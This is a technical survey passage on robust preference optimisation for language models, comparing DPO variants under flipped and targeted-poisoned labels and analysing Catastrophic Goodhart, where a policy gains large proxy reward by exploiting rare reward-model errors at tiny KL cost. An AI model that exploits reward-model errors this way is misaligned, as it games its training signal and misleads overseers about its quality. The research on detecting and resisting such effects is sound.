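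Yang and colleagues tested KLDPO against Dr. DPO on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit. Their policy is a linear scoring rule on fixed text features, not a full language model. They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs where a flip changes the gradient most, and in a targeted attack that steers training towards a chosen policy. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns on clean labels, so lower is better.

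| Training | Clean labels | Random flips | High-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a quadratic pull to the reference | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Under the targeted attack, Dr. DPO ended nearly four times as far from the clean policy as plain DPO did. Yang and colleagues explain that Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs that are easy to fit, and these may be the attacked ones. Once the policy has learned the attacker's pattern, the clean labels that contradict it look like noise.

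KLDPO's figures hardly vary despite the warning about outliers, but Yang and colleagues capped its weights at 10, so no single pair could dominate. An ordinary quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference produced a similar pattern. Performance fell somewhat on clean labels, and targeted flips did much less damage. KLDPO may therefore have resisted the attack mainly by learning less from the labels.

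Under random flips, Dr. DPO ended twice as far from the clean policy as plain DPO, even though in theory these flips shouldn't change its best policy. Random flips weaken the gradient of its loss, which isn't convex, so training may have stopped short of the optimum.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, tested KLDPO at τ = 1 on rankings of four responses, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They measured the correlation between the model's ranking and the clean ranking. When they swapped the two closest responses in 40% of the training rankings, KLDPO scored 0.318 and DPO 0.291. When they instead moved a lower-ranked response to the top in 40% of them, KLDPO scored 0.296 and DPO 0.302. KLDPO lost its advantage when the errors were severe, as one would expect of a method that emphasises large losses, but the differences are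 small.

These two comparisons vary label quality but not user preferences. A fair test of the two directions would vary both. For example, one could run KLDPO, Dr. DPO and plain DPO over a range of β in Xu and colleagues' emotion experiment, with some labels flipped before training and the mix of anger and fear changed at evaluation.

### Using more than the loss

Corrections at the level of single labels also come in two opposite forms. Write ℓ(M) for the loss of the recorded label, ℓ(−M) for that of its reverse and ε for the assumed flip rate. Label smoothing, known as cDPO, and rDPO use

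cDPO: (1 − ε) ℓ(M) + ε ℓ(−M)

rDPO: [(1 − ε) ℓ(M) − ε ℓ(−M)] / (1 − 2ε).

cDPO softens every label, with the same effect on unanimous labels as an adversary who can reverse a share ε of them. But random flips have already softened the data, so cDPO moves further from the clean preferences. The subtraction in rDPO undoes the softening, and its average over random flips equals the clean loss exactly. In Wu and colleagues' test with 40% flips, cDPO reached 55.3% accuracy, almost the same as plain DPO. The weakness of rDPO is its assumption that flips are independent of everything else, which explains its failure under the targeted attack.

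Several methods from 2026 try to identify the wrong labels, including Winsorised DPO, which appeared in March. Winsorising means replacing extreme values with a less extreme cutoff, and *PORT* (2026) describes the method as limiting the influence of outlying pairs. Its revised version, *CompassDPO* (2026), presents the method as a way to control training dynamics, guided by the implicit reward margin. Limiting influence in this way keeps a few mistakes from dominating, but it also restricts the influence of a small group with unusual preferences.

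RE-PO uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each label is correct, then weights the recorded and reversed labels accordingly in training. If one label in ten is wrong and the model gives a recorded choice a probability of 10%, the label has a 50% chance of being right. If four in ten are wrong, that chance falls to 14%. *PLC-DPO* (2026) adds a third possibility, that the pair is a tie and carries no information about preferences. Both methods assume that there is a correct answer to recover, so they can mistake a real minority preference for an error and reverse it.

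*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) learns a weight for each pair. In simulations, one setting of the method reversed 27% to 85% of the flipped labels, and more of them when the flips were clear-cut, while wrongly altering at most 0.05% of the clean ones. Its relative error was 0.026 lower than rDPO's under random flips and 0.030 lower when the flips depended on the pair's features. Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO in both cases. Every method in this comparison was tuned on clean validation data, which supplies information that the training losses lack.

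Evidence can also come from outside the policy. *PORT* describes Filtered DPO, which scores each pair with an existing reward model and drops pairs whose margin is too small. This helps only if the reward model doesn't share the annotators' bias. Repeated labels distinguish error from disagreement better. If an annotator reverses a choice on a second look, the first label may well have been a mistake. But if annotators from one country keep choosing the practical answer, they probably prefer it, and a worst-case weight on that group is then appropriate.

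## Where both uses of KL fail: heavy tails and missing support

Hu and Hong require the loss to have a finite exponential average. The counterpart in RLHF is that exp(r/β) must have a finite average over the reference policy's responses. If such an average is infinite at every temperature, a KL ball of any size around the centre contains distributions with an arbitrarily large mean loss or reward. The robust objective is then infinite, and in RLHF a policy can reach arbitrarily high average reward-model scores with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* is named after this RLHF failure and Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

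Both uses of KL also share the limit on support: whatever the centre leaves out stays out.

### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

Take the earlier distribution in which a quantity exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, so that its mean is 2. Let it now be the proxy reward of responses from the reference policy. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. A new policy raises their total probability to 0.001 and scales everything else down slightly. Its divergence from the reference is

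0.001 ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0105 nats.

Responses above the threshold have an average reward of 20,000, so the mean reward rises from 2 to about 22. If the rewards had an exponential distribution with the same mean of 2, no policy could reach a mean reward of 22 with a KL divergence below 7.6 nats.

A higher threshold gives the same gain with a smaller KL divergence. Putting 0.00001 of the probability on scores above one million also adds 20 to the mean, with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. Raising β therefore doesn't help. Even at β = 1,000, the first policy gains 20 and incurs a penalty of 10.5, and for any larger β, some higher threshold still gives a gain that exceeds the penalty.

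If the extreme scores are errors, none of this gain is real. The new policy writes the same kinds of response as the reference 99.9% of the time, so its true reward hardly changes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves the general result without assuming anything about how errors relate to true reward. For any heavy-tailed proxy, any reward target and any KL limit, there is a policy whose proxy reward exceeds the target and whose KL stays below the limit. As the KL goes to zero, a light-tailed true reward returns to its value under the reference. The proof carries over to language models because a token-by-token policy can reproduce any reweighting of whole responses, and the divergences at each token add up to the divergence over whole responses.

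"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a policy that is no better than the reference. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which overoptimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The policies above are examples of the weak form.

The theorem also doesn't show that training finds such policies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* concedes that with a fixed β, reward and KL will more likely both grow, and true reward may grow with them. It predicts a worse outcome with a KL target like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. In its informal model, a policy can change the quality of its responses, how often it exploits errors and how extreme those errors are. Exploiting more extreme errors increases KL, so to keep KL fixed the policy has to lower quality or exploit errors less often.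 Once the proxy reward is large, lowering quality reduces it only a little, while exploiting errors less often reduces it a lot. This argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it.

An infinite robust loss seems less likely in preference training than an unlimited proxy reward. For a badly misranked pair, the DPO loss is close to β times the log-ratio gap, so exp(ℓ/τ) grows like the probability ratio raised to the power β/τ. In Xu and colleagues' runs with β = 0.01 and τ = 0.005, that power is 2, so the robust objective is finite as long as the squared ratio has a finite average, which it does if the log-ratio gaps are roughly normal.

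### Why light tails are not always enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. It proves that if the true reward and the error are independent under the reference policy, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal RLHF policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

Suppose the true reward and the error are both normal, with variances of 1 and 4. The optimal policy raises the average true reward by 1/β and the average error by 4/β. At β = 0.5, its KL divergence from the reference is 10 nats, and it has gained 10 in proxy reward, of which 2 is true reward. Although most of the gain is error, the average true reward keeps rising as β falls.

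The theorem's definition of a light tail is slightly too weak. It includes exponential tails, but if the reward r has an exponential tail, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite when β is small enough, and no optimal policy exists. This problem does not arise with normal tails.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* says that real reward models seem to violate it. In its counterexample, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 if the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from responses whose true reward is in that interval. The paper says their average true reward approaches 0 as the score increases. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, the top of the interval, because a response there needs a smaller error to reach a given score. With either limit, the average true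 reward levels off even though the true reward and the error are both light-tailed.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. If the errors are normally distributed but more spread out at some levels of quality than at others, a large N selects responses from the level with the widest spread. When the worst responses have the widest spread, best-of-N does even worse than a random choice. In one simulated failure, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

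Dependence between the true reward and the error isn't always harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let the two be jointly normal with any correlation. If the true reward has the larger variance, it keeps rising as the proxy does. Their formula also gives a simpler condition: the true reward rises whenever it correlates positively with the proxy to begin with.

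A heavy-tailed error that depends on the true reward can produce the strong form of Goodhart's law. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the true reward has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and large errors tend to accompany low true rewards. With the 1/t² error tail used above, responses with a proxy score above 100 have an average true reward of about 0.0001, and this average goes to zero as the threshold rises. A lighter power-law tail makes the average fall faster, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how much true reward is lost.

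### Measurements on real reward models

*Catastrophic Goodhart* reports tests on two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. The Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail. A search found an adversarial string with a score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the base model, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used that string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and an average score about 0.02 higher.

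A model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Its scores may still follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values, and samples of this size can't show whether they do. Gui and colleagues prove that what happens in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on best-of-N until N is around 1/δ. In their simulations with errors from a Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal but has heavier tails, the true reward began to fall before N = 512 when the tails were very heavy. With 30 degrees of freedom it was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

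Newer work measures true quality as well as the shape of the score distribution. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response. One of the six involved a 7B Starling model, from the family that had shown no clear heavy tail. Selecting the best of 32 responses with this model lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points.

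The spread of the top scores did worse than chance at predicting where limiting N would improve results. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this well, about as well as directly checking whether the top-scoring responses were correct. A light-tailed score distribution is therefore weak reassurance about RLHF. However, these results come from selecting among 32 responses, so they provide no evidence about the much rarer responses that RL can reach.

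The same reward model can behave differently when its input format changes. Gui and colleagues used Tulu-3 8B to score a fixed set of answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at N = 64 when the model was given both question and answer, but when it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6 points. Masking the question while keeping the conversation format produced no clear fall, which suggests that the change of format mattered.

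### Bounded rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests bounding the reward to prevent the failure it describes. If rewards lie in an interval of width 1, the earlier bound M√(KL/2) limits the gain to about 0.07 at a KL of 0.0105 nats. The reward for each response has to be bounded. Putting only the average reward through a bounded function doesn't work, because a policy can still push that average very high with a few extreme responses and then improve its objective by reducing KL.

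Clipping has a drawback when the large rewards are real. In the paper's example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses. This matters less for rewards learned from comparisons, because under Bradley-Terry a reward gap of 20 already means odds of 485 million to one, and no realistic number of human labels could support a larger gap.

But a bounded reward rules out only the unlimited case. The scores from the judge that overrated rare bad outputs never exceeded 1, but the policy trained on them with β = 0.1 still produced bad outputs 99.6% of the time.

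### Rare responses and coverage

That failure comes from a more general weakness of KL, which grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Raising a response's probability to 1% adds 0.08 nats of KL if the reference produces it once in a million samples, and 0.22 nats if once in a trillion. A dataset of a million responses would contain the first response about once. It would almost certainly not contain the second, so the reward model's score for it is close to a guess, yet the penalty is less than three times as large.

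Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the penalty should grow with the ratio itself. Their measure of how well the reference covers a policy is the average of π/π_ref under that policy, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. If e is the error in the reward, then

E_π|e| = E_ref[(π/π_ref)|e|] ≤ √( E_ref[e²] × (1 + χ²) ).

The first factor under the root is the mean squared error on the reference's own responses, which a developer can hope to measure. Multiplying it by the second factor and taking the root gives a limit on the average error under the new policy. For the faulty judge, the mean squared error is 0.04 and the policy at β = 0.1 has a chi-squared divergence of 98, which gives a limit of 1.99. The actual average error is also 1.99. The policy's KL divergence is only 4.6 nats, which is little indication of an error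 this large.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible responses and a dataset of n comparisons. The reference policy assigns probability 1/2 to a standard response, 1/(2n) to each of two rare responses, A and B, and the rest to a fourth response. The true rewards are 0.5 for the standard response, 1 for A and 0 for the other two. The learner knows that one of A and B has reward 1 and the other 0, but not which. In about 14% of datasets neither A nor B appears, so the learner can't tell which is better and may pick B.

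The table shows the policies that follow from this mistake for n = 1,000. χPO is the method that Huang and colleagues propose.

| β | DPO, standard response | DPO, response B | χPO, standard response | χPO, response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.4% | 1.1% | 79.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 86.6% | 12.8% | 95.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 99.4% | 0.5% |

At β = 0.05, DPO makes B about 1,900 times as likely as it was under the reference, while χPO makes it about ten times as likely. DPO also makes the standard response less likely, even though that response was in the data. Several groups have likewise observed in practice that DPO lowers the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses.

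DPO doesn't fail at every β in this example. If β is 1/ln n, about 0.145 here, DPO gives the standard response 94% of the time, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as χPO's does. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show failure at all values of β.

### Changing the DPO loss

χPO replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with a function φ:

−log σ( β φ(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β φ(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ), where φ(z) = z + log z.

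It also clips the difference inside σ. The method combines a chi-squared penalty, which produces the extra z, with a KL penalty, which produces the logarithm. A chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and then one can't recover the reward from the policy as DPO does. A KL term with any positive weight, however small, prevents this.

Making a response 1,000 times as likely requires a reward higher by 6.9β under DPO and by about 1,006β under χPO. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, a KL-penalised policy can multiply a response's probability by up to e²⁰, or 485 million, whereas the limit for χPO is around 20, up to a constant factor.

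With a suitable β, the χPO policy's reward is at most a constant times √(C/n) below that of any chosen comparison policy, where C is the comparison policy's coverage measure. Ordinary DPO's error depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. χPO can therefore do nearly as well as any policy whose responses appear often enough in the data. It can't find response A in the example, and no other method could from the same data.

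The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, responses sampled from the reference policy, and a model flexible enough to represent the best policy for the combined penalty. The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. Using a single β for every comparison policy worsens the rate from √(C/n) to C/√n. The constant includes e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards, and this factor is about 22,000 at R = 5. The result therefore shows how the error scales with coverage and data but doesn't give a useful estimate of its size.

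Chi-squared penalties can also be too cautious. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared selection rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tasks with up to 1,024 samples. Rules based on KL eventually raised the proxy while lowering true quality, and the chi-squared rule stopped improving early. A rule that moved between the two for each prompt did better than either. It leans towards chi-squared when the scores have a heavy tail. However, the paper scales all rewards to between 0 and 1, so a heavy tail here means that many responses score close to the maximum. The heavy tails found on some prompts are therefore not evidence of catastrophic Goodhart.

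### Rényi penalties and occupancy measures

The Rényi divergence of order α is log E_ref[(π/π_ref)^α]/(α − 1). It approaches KL as α goes to 1, and at order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). Higher orders give more weight to large ratios. The table applies three divergences to the heavy-tailed example. Each row is a policy that adds 20 to the mean reward.

| Threshold | Probability above it | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Rényi, order 3 |
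|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.001 | 0.0105 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 1 million | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 100 | 10.4 |
| 100 million | 0.0000001 | 0.000002 | 100 | 12.7 |

Using rarer responses to achieve the same gain requires less KL divergence but more order-3 Rényi divergence. A bound on the Rényi divergence of order α keeps the mean finite if the reward has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). For order 3, this is the moment of order 1.5, which is finite here. Order 2 requires a finite variance, which this distribution just lacks, so a policy spreading its probability over many thresholds could still reach an unlimited mean within a chi-squared ball (the order-2 case).

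In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the best policy under a limit on Rényi divergence. The policy drops responses whose reward r does not exceed a threshold t and weights the others by (r − t)^(1/(α − 1)). This power replaces the exponential weight used under KL. They also prove that the gain in proxy reward has a finite limit for tails of the form exp(−t^θ), including those heavier than exponential. The theorem does not cover power-law tails such as 1/t², and a limit on the proxy gain does not guarantee that the true reward improves.

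In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues created a heavy tail by raising scores to a power of up to 10, which keeps their order but turns a 2 into 256 at the eighth power. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these scores with GRPO and used a stronger reward model to measure true quality. Under a KL penalty, true quality rose and then collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, true quality rose and then levelled off. The result was similar when a policy attacked a reward model directly with token sequences, many of which can be meaningless as text.

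All the runs in the main experiment used β = 1. For a given policy, a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so the Rényi runs had the stronger penalty. Part of their stability may come from staying closer to the reference policy. Comparing them with KL runs at several larger values of β would separate the effect of the penalty's strength from the effect of the type of divergence.

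In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compare policies by their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, instead of the usual comparison of actions. If a car takes one wrong turning, only one of its actions differs from the reference, but so does every place it visits afterwards. Laidlaw et al. prove that, under the correlation assumption that Liu, Sun and Zheng also use, the proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty on occupancy gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

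In tests including traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, penalties on occupancy led to higher true reward than penalties on actions. Chi-squared penalties were also less sensitive to their coefficient than KL penalties and often did better. For a language model answering a single prompt, switching from actions to occupancy should matter less, because the text so far already records every earlier action. *Catastrophic Goodhart* adds that KL's weakness with heavy tails remains when the penalty is applied to occupancy measures.

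### Responses and preferences that the centre leaves out

None of these divergences helps with a response that has zero probability under the reference. Like KL, chi-squared and Rényi divergences of order above 1 are infinite for any distribution that gives such a response positive probability. Real language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be so small that no feasible amount of sampling would produce the response. The adversarial string found for Starling, for example, had a log-probability of about −1,340.

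This limit is partly useful for the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues allow the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount where the reference has zero probability, and an infinite penalty there keeps the policy away. But training can then only reweight responses the reference can already produce, so if the reference has no good answer to a prompt, training cannot find one at any value of β.

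This limit has no such benefit for an ambiguity set. If one prompt in a million in the preference data is in Portuguese, the adversary can make that share thousands of times larger, as in the earlier calculation for joint sets. But if no prompt is in Portuguese, the share stays at zero at every radius, even if one future prompt in a thousand will be in Portuguese. Whether the robust model accounts for those users at all can therefore depend on a single record. Likewise, the adversary cannot give any weight to a preference that no annotator expressed.

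Wasserstein sets remove this barrier, so the adversary can put probability on a Portuguese prompt that lies close to a recorded English one. They also handle the heavy-tailed example better. If the distance between two outcomes is the difference in their rewards, two distributions whose means differ by 20 are at least 20 apart in Wasserstein distance, whether the threshold is ten thousand or 100 million.

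But they need a meaningful distance between comparisons, which is hard to find. Adding "not" to a question may reverse the right answer while barely changing the question's numerical representation, and translating the question may change the representation a lot even though the answer stays the same.

The loss must also grow no faster than the distance. Moving a share ε of the probability over a distance D uses εD of the radius. If the loss grows with D², the move raises the expected loss by about εD², and the worst case is again infinite at any radius. A Wasserstein set therefore replaces a condition on the tails of the data with one on the smoothness of the model's loss, which is hard to check for neural networks. The gradient penalty that Xu and colleagues use in WDPO measures the slope of the loss only at recorded comparisons, and a prompt far from all of them may have a much higher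 loss than those slopes suggest.

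## Training with an ambiguity set and a KL penalty together

Methods that guard against a change in the data usually keep the KL penalty, so one training run contains two KL divergences. The coefficient β limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, and ρ or τ limits how far the adversary shifts the data distribution. Each term can change the effect of the other, depending on whether the loss that the adversary maximises includes the penalty and on which part of the update the adversary's weights multiply.

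### How β changes the adversary in KLDPO

KLDPO has no separate penalty term, because β is already inside the DPO loss. That loss is −log σ(βh), where h is the log-ratio gap between winner and loser. At temperature τ, the adversary weights each pair in proportion to

exp(ℓ/τ) = (1 + e^(−βh))^(1/τ).

When the policy ranks a pair badly wrong, each further nat in the wrong direction multiplies the pair's weight by about e^(β/τ). Near h = 0, where training starts, the factor is e^(β/(2τ)). The ratio β/τ therefore determines how sharply the adversary's weights rise with the error. It was 0.1 to 0.2 in the emotion runs of Xu and colleagues and about ten times higher, 1 to 2, in their runs with the larger Llama models, although β was a tenth as large in the Llama runs.

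Raising β to keep the policy near the reference while holding τ fixed also makes the adversary put more weight on high-loss examples. Fixing the radius instead of τ removes this side effect early in training, when β scales all the differences in loss equally.

Tuning one coefficient can sometimes replace tuning the other. If the data contain both labels for every pair and the policy can fit each pair separately, the policy at the end of KLDPO training matches the one from plain DPO with β multiplied by 1 + 1/τ.

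This equivalence no longer holds when prompts share parameters, as they do in any real network. Suppose a policy can adjust only how strongly it tends to give warm answers and brief ones. In 60% of the records, annotators prefer a warm answer to a neutral one, and in 30% they prefer a brief answer to a long one. In the other 10%, they prefer an answer that is neither warm nor brief to one that is both. The best implicit rewards are as follows.

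| Training | Reward for warmth | Reward for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.70 | 0.81 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

Dividing these rewards by β gives the shift in the policy's log-probabilities. Doubling β in plain DPO halves both shifts, which matches KLDPO on warmth but leaves the preference for brevity three times as strong as in KLDPO. The adversary in KLDPO has doubled the weight of the third group from 10% to 20%, and the preference for brevity shrinks most because fewer records support it. In a model of this kind, β only scales the policy's shift from the reference, while τ also changes its direction.

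### A penalty inside the loss that the adversary sees

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversary to GRPO training on mathematics problems. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. The method sorts prompts into bins by how often the model has recently found a correct answer within eight attempts. The adversary weights each bin in proportion to the exponential of its smoothed average loss.

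An entropy term restrains this adversary. Up to a constant, it is a KL penalty for moving away from equal weights on all bins, with a fixed temperature. With ten bins, the resulting objective exceeds the worst bin's loss by at most 2.3 times that temperature. The policy has its own KL penalty, measured from the base model, and the loss passed to the adversary includes it:

loss = −(clipped advantage term) + β KL(π || π_ref).

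A bin in which the policy has drifted from the base model therefore looks harder than it is. The effect could be large, because GRPO advantages for one prompt add up to zero. If the loss is computed with the same policy that generated the responses, the advantage term averages zero on every prompt, and only the KL term distinguishes the bins. After a few gradient steps the advantage term is no longer zero, but it reflects the progress of the update more than the difficulty of the prompt.

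The training logs fit this reading. Early in training, the adversary gave more weight to prompts that the model solved more often than most, and less to prompts that the model never solved. Panaganti and colleagues interpret the prompts given more weight as the frontier of what the model can learn. Drift would produce a similar pattern, because when every response to a prompt is wrong, all of them receive the same reward and the policy changes little on that prompt. Logging the two parts of the loss separately would show which one the adversary's weights followed.

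The weights also change the relative strength of the KL penalty, because the method applies them only to the advantages. In a bin with a weight of 3, the reward term counts three times and the KL term once, which is equivalent to dividing β by 3 in that bin. Panaganti and colleagues describe their update as equivalent, in expectation, to the group-robust objective, but that objective would apply the weights to the whole loss and leave the balance between reward and penalty unchanged within each bin. With their update, drift can raise a bin's weight, and the higher weight then permits more drift, up to a cap. A lower β would also allow more drift, but on all prompts at once, and it would weaken the signal that the adversary responds to.

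On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight rose from 56.3% to 63.7%, a gain of 7.4 points (reported as a relative gain of 13.13%). A second method, which kept the weights unchanged and sampled more responses for some bins with the same average compute, reached 62.3% and did slightly better than reweighting on the other two model sizes. Much of the improvement may therefore come from concentrating effort on useful prompts, which doesn't require a worst case. In a small test on the MATH benchmark, which measures robustness more directly, accuracy on the worst group of problems rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. None of the reported comparisons varies β, so they don't show how strongly the ambiguity set and the KL penalty interact.

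### Reweighting parts of a response

In KL-DRTO, the adversary reweights parts of responses. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, built it on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which gives the policy a reward at every token instead of only at the end. A DPO model, trained beforehand, supplies most of the signal. The reward for a token is

β₁ log(π_DPO/π_ref) − β log(π/π_ref),

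with the reward model's score added at the last token. The second term is the KL penalty.

Each training step then has four stages.

1. The program cuts every response into spans at tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 5%. These often mark the start of a new step in the reasoning. A span has at least 16 tokens, and a response has at most eight spans.
2. It averages the loss of PPO, the RL algorithm that makes the updates, over the tokens of each span. The nominal distribution gives every response in the batch the same weight and divides it equally among the response's spans.
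3. It uses Hu and Hong's formula to find the temperature that matches the fixed radius ρ for the spans in the batch. KLDPO's algorithm fixes τ instead.
4. It calculates the tilted weights, treats them as constants, and makes a PPO update on the weighted loss.

Before the policy has moved on a batch, PPO's loss is minus the advantage, so the highest losses belong to spans that turned out worse than expected. The adversary therefore makes training discourage bad spans more than it encourages good ones. Jin and colleagues describe the high-loss spans as difficult, but that description suits supervised learning, where a high loss means a poor fit.

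The KL penalty is part of the advantage. When a token is much more likely under the policy than under the reference, the penalty lowers the token's advantage and raises its span's loss. The adversary then gives the span more weight, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference. In the group method, a higher weight instead loosens the penalty. The effect is modest at the radius of 0.01 that Jin and colleagues use, where a span whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean gets about 15% more weight than an average one.

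The table gives accuracy in percent. The first four columns are for Llama3-8B trained on mathematics and the last three for Qwen3-8B trained on code. χ²-DRTO replaces the KL set with a chi-squared one.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K in Spanish | MATH-500 | GPQA | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 61.4 | 63.6 | 17.4 | 24.8 | 84.8 | 69.4 | 40.5 |
| RTO | 73.2 | 66.0 | 18.0 | 26.3 | 87.8 | 60.6 | 37.8 |
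| KL-DRTO | 77.3 | 67.6 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 70.2 | 40.5 |
| χ²-DRTO | 78.7 | 66.8 | 22.4 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 |

The headline gains over RTO are 4.4 points on MATH-500, from χ²-DRTO, and 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench, from KL-DRTO. Plain SFT matched KL-DRTO's LiveCodeBench score exactly. On MATH-500, KL-DRTO gained 0.8 points over RTO (four problems out of 500), and plain DPO did better, at 20.1%. KL-DRTO scored 2.4 points lower than RTO on HumanEval (also four problems). Its clearest gain in mathematics was 4.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school problems close to the training data. Each result comes from a single training run.

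The KL coefficient also differed, at 0.005 for both versions of DRTO and 0.01 for RTO. The DRTO runs collected 512 responses at a time, and the RTO runs collected 256. An RTO run with the DRTO settings would show how much of the gain comes from the adversary and how much from the weaker penalty.

The comparison between KL and chi-squared has a similar problem. KL-DRTO used a radius of 0.01, which for small sets corresponds to a chi-squared radius of 0.02, but χ²-DRTO used 0.1. The robust loss is therefore 0.32 standard deviations above the mean for χ²-DRTO, compared with 0.14 for KL-DRTO. The chi-squared version may have done better on MATH-500 because its adversary was stronger.

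Having the adversary weight spans rather than whole responses made little difference to the KL version. With whole responses, accuracy was 76.8% on GSM8K and 18.6% on MATH-500, one problem fewer than with spans. Training took 11 hours 41 minutes, 1.17 times as long as RTO.

### A new centre at every update

In the methods so far, the policy's penalty refers to a fixed model. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, use an algorithm in which both centres move. They call it DRO-REBEL, and their revised version appeared in April. It extends REBEL, which samples two responses to each prompt from the current policy π_t and fits the next policy by least squares:

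loss = ( (1/η) [log(π(y₁|x)/π_t(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_t(y₂|x))] − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] )².

A perfect fit maximises the average reward minus (1/η) KL(π || π_t). So 1/η plays the role of β, but the penalty is centred on the previous policy, π_t. DRO-REBEL puts a KL ball around the current batch of prompts, response pairs and reward differences, and trains on the worst-case distribution in that ball. At the next update, both the KL penalty and the ball start from the new policy.

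The KL step penalises distance from the previous policy, not from the original model. With a fixed reward, T perfect updates give the ordinary RLHF policy with β = 1/(ηT). In the emotion experiment, Sahu and Wells set η to 0.01 and ran 40 updates, which corresponds to an overall β of 2.5, compared with 0.1 in their DPO runs. The appendix also describes the SFT model as a fixed reference for the REBEL runs, and if so, β would stay at 1/η = 100. Either way, the optimum of the REBEL objective is much closer to the original model than that of the DPO objective, so comparing their curves doesn't isolate the effect of the ambiguity set.

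At the start of an update, before the policy has changed, a pair's loss is its squared reward difference. The adversary therefore starts by giving the most weight to the pairs that differ most in reward, while KLDPO's adversary starts with equal weights. Squared errors also make the exponential average more likely to diverge. If the noise in the reward differences is normal with variance s², the average of exp(loss/τ) is infinite unless τ exceeds 2s². Sahu and Wells avoid this by assuming a bounded loss.

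Here the ambiguity set is a poor substitute for a stronger KL penalty. If the noise is symmetric and the policy can fit each pair separately, the robust fit equals the ordinary fit at any temperature τ for which the average of exp(loss/τ) is finite. The fit changes only when the noise is asymmetric. Suppose the recorded reward difference is 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The ordinary target is 0.8, and the robust target at τ = 1 is 0.36, which has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient 1/η by 2.2.

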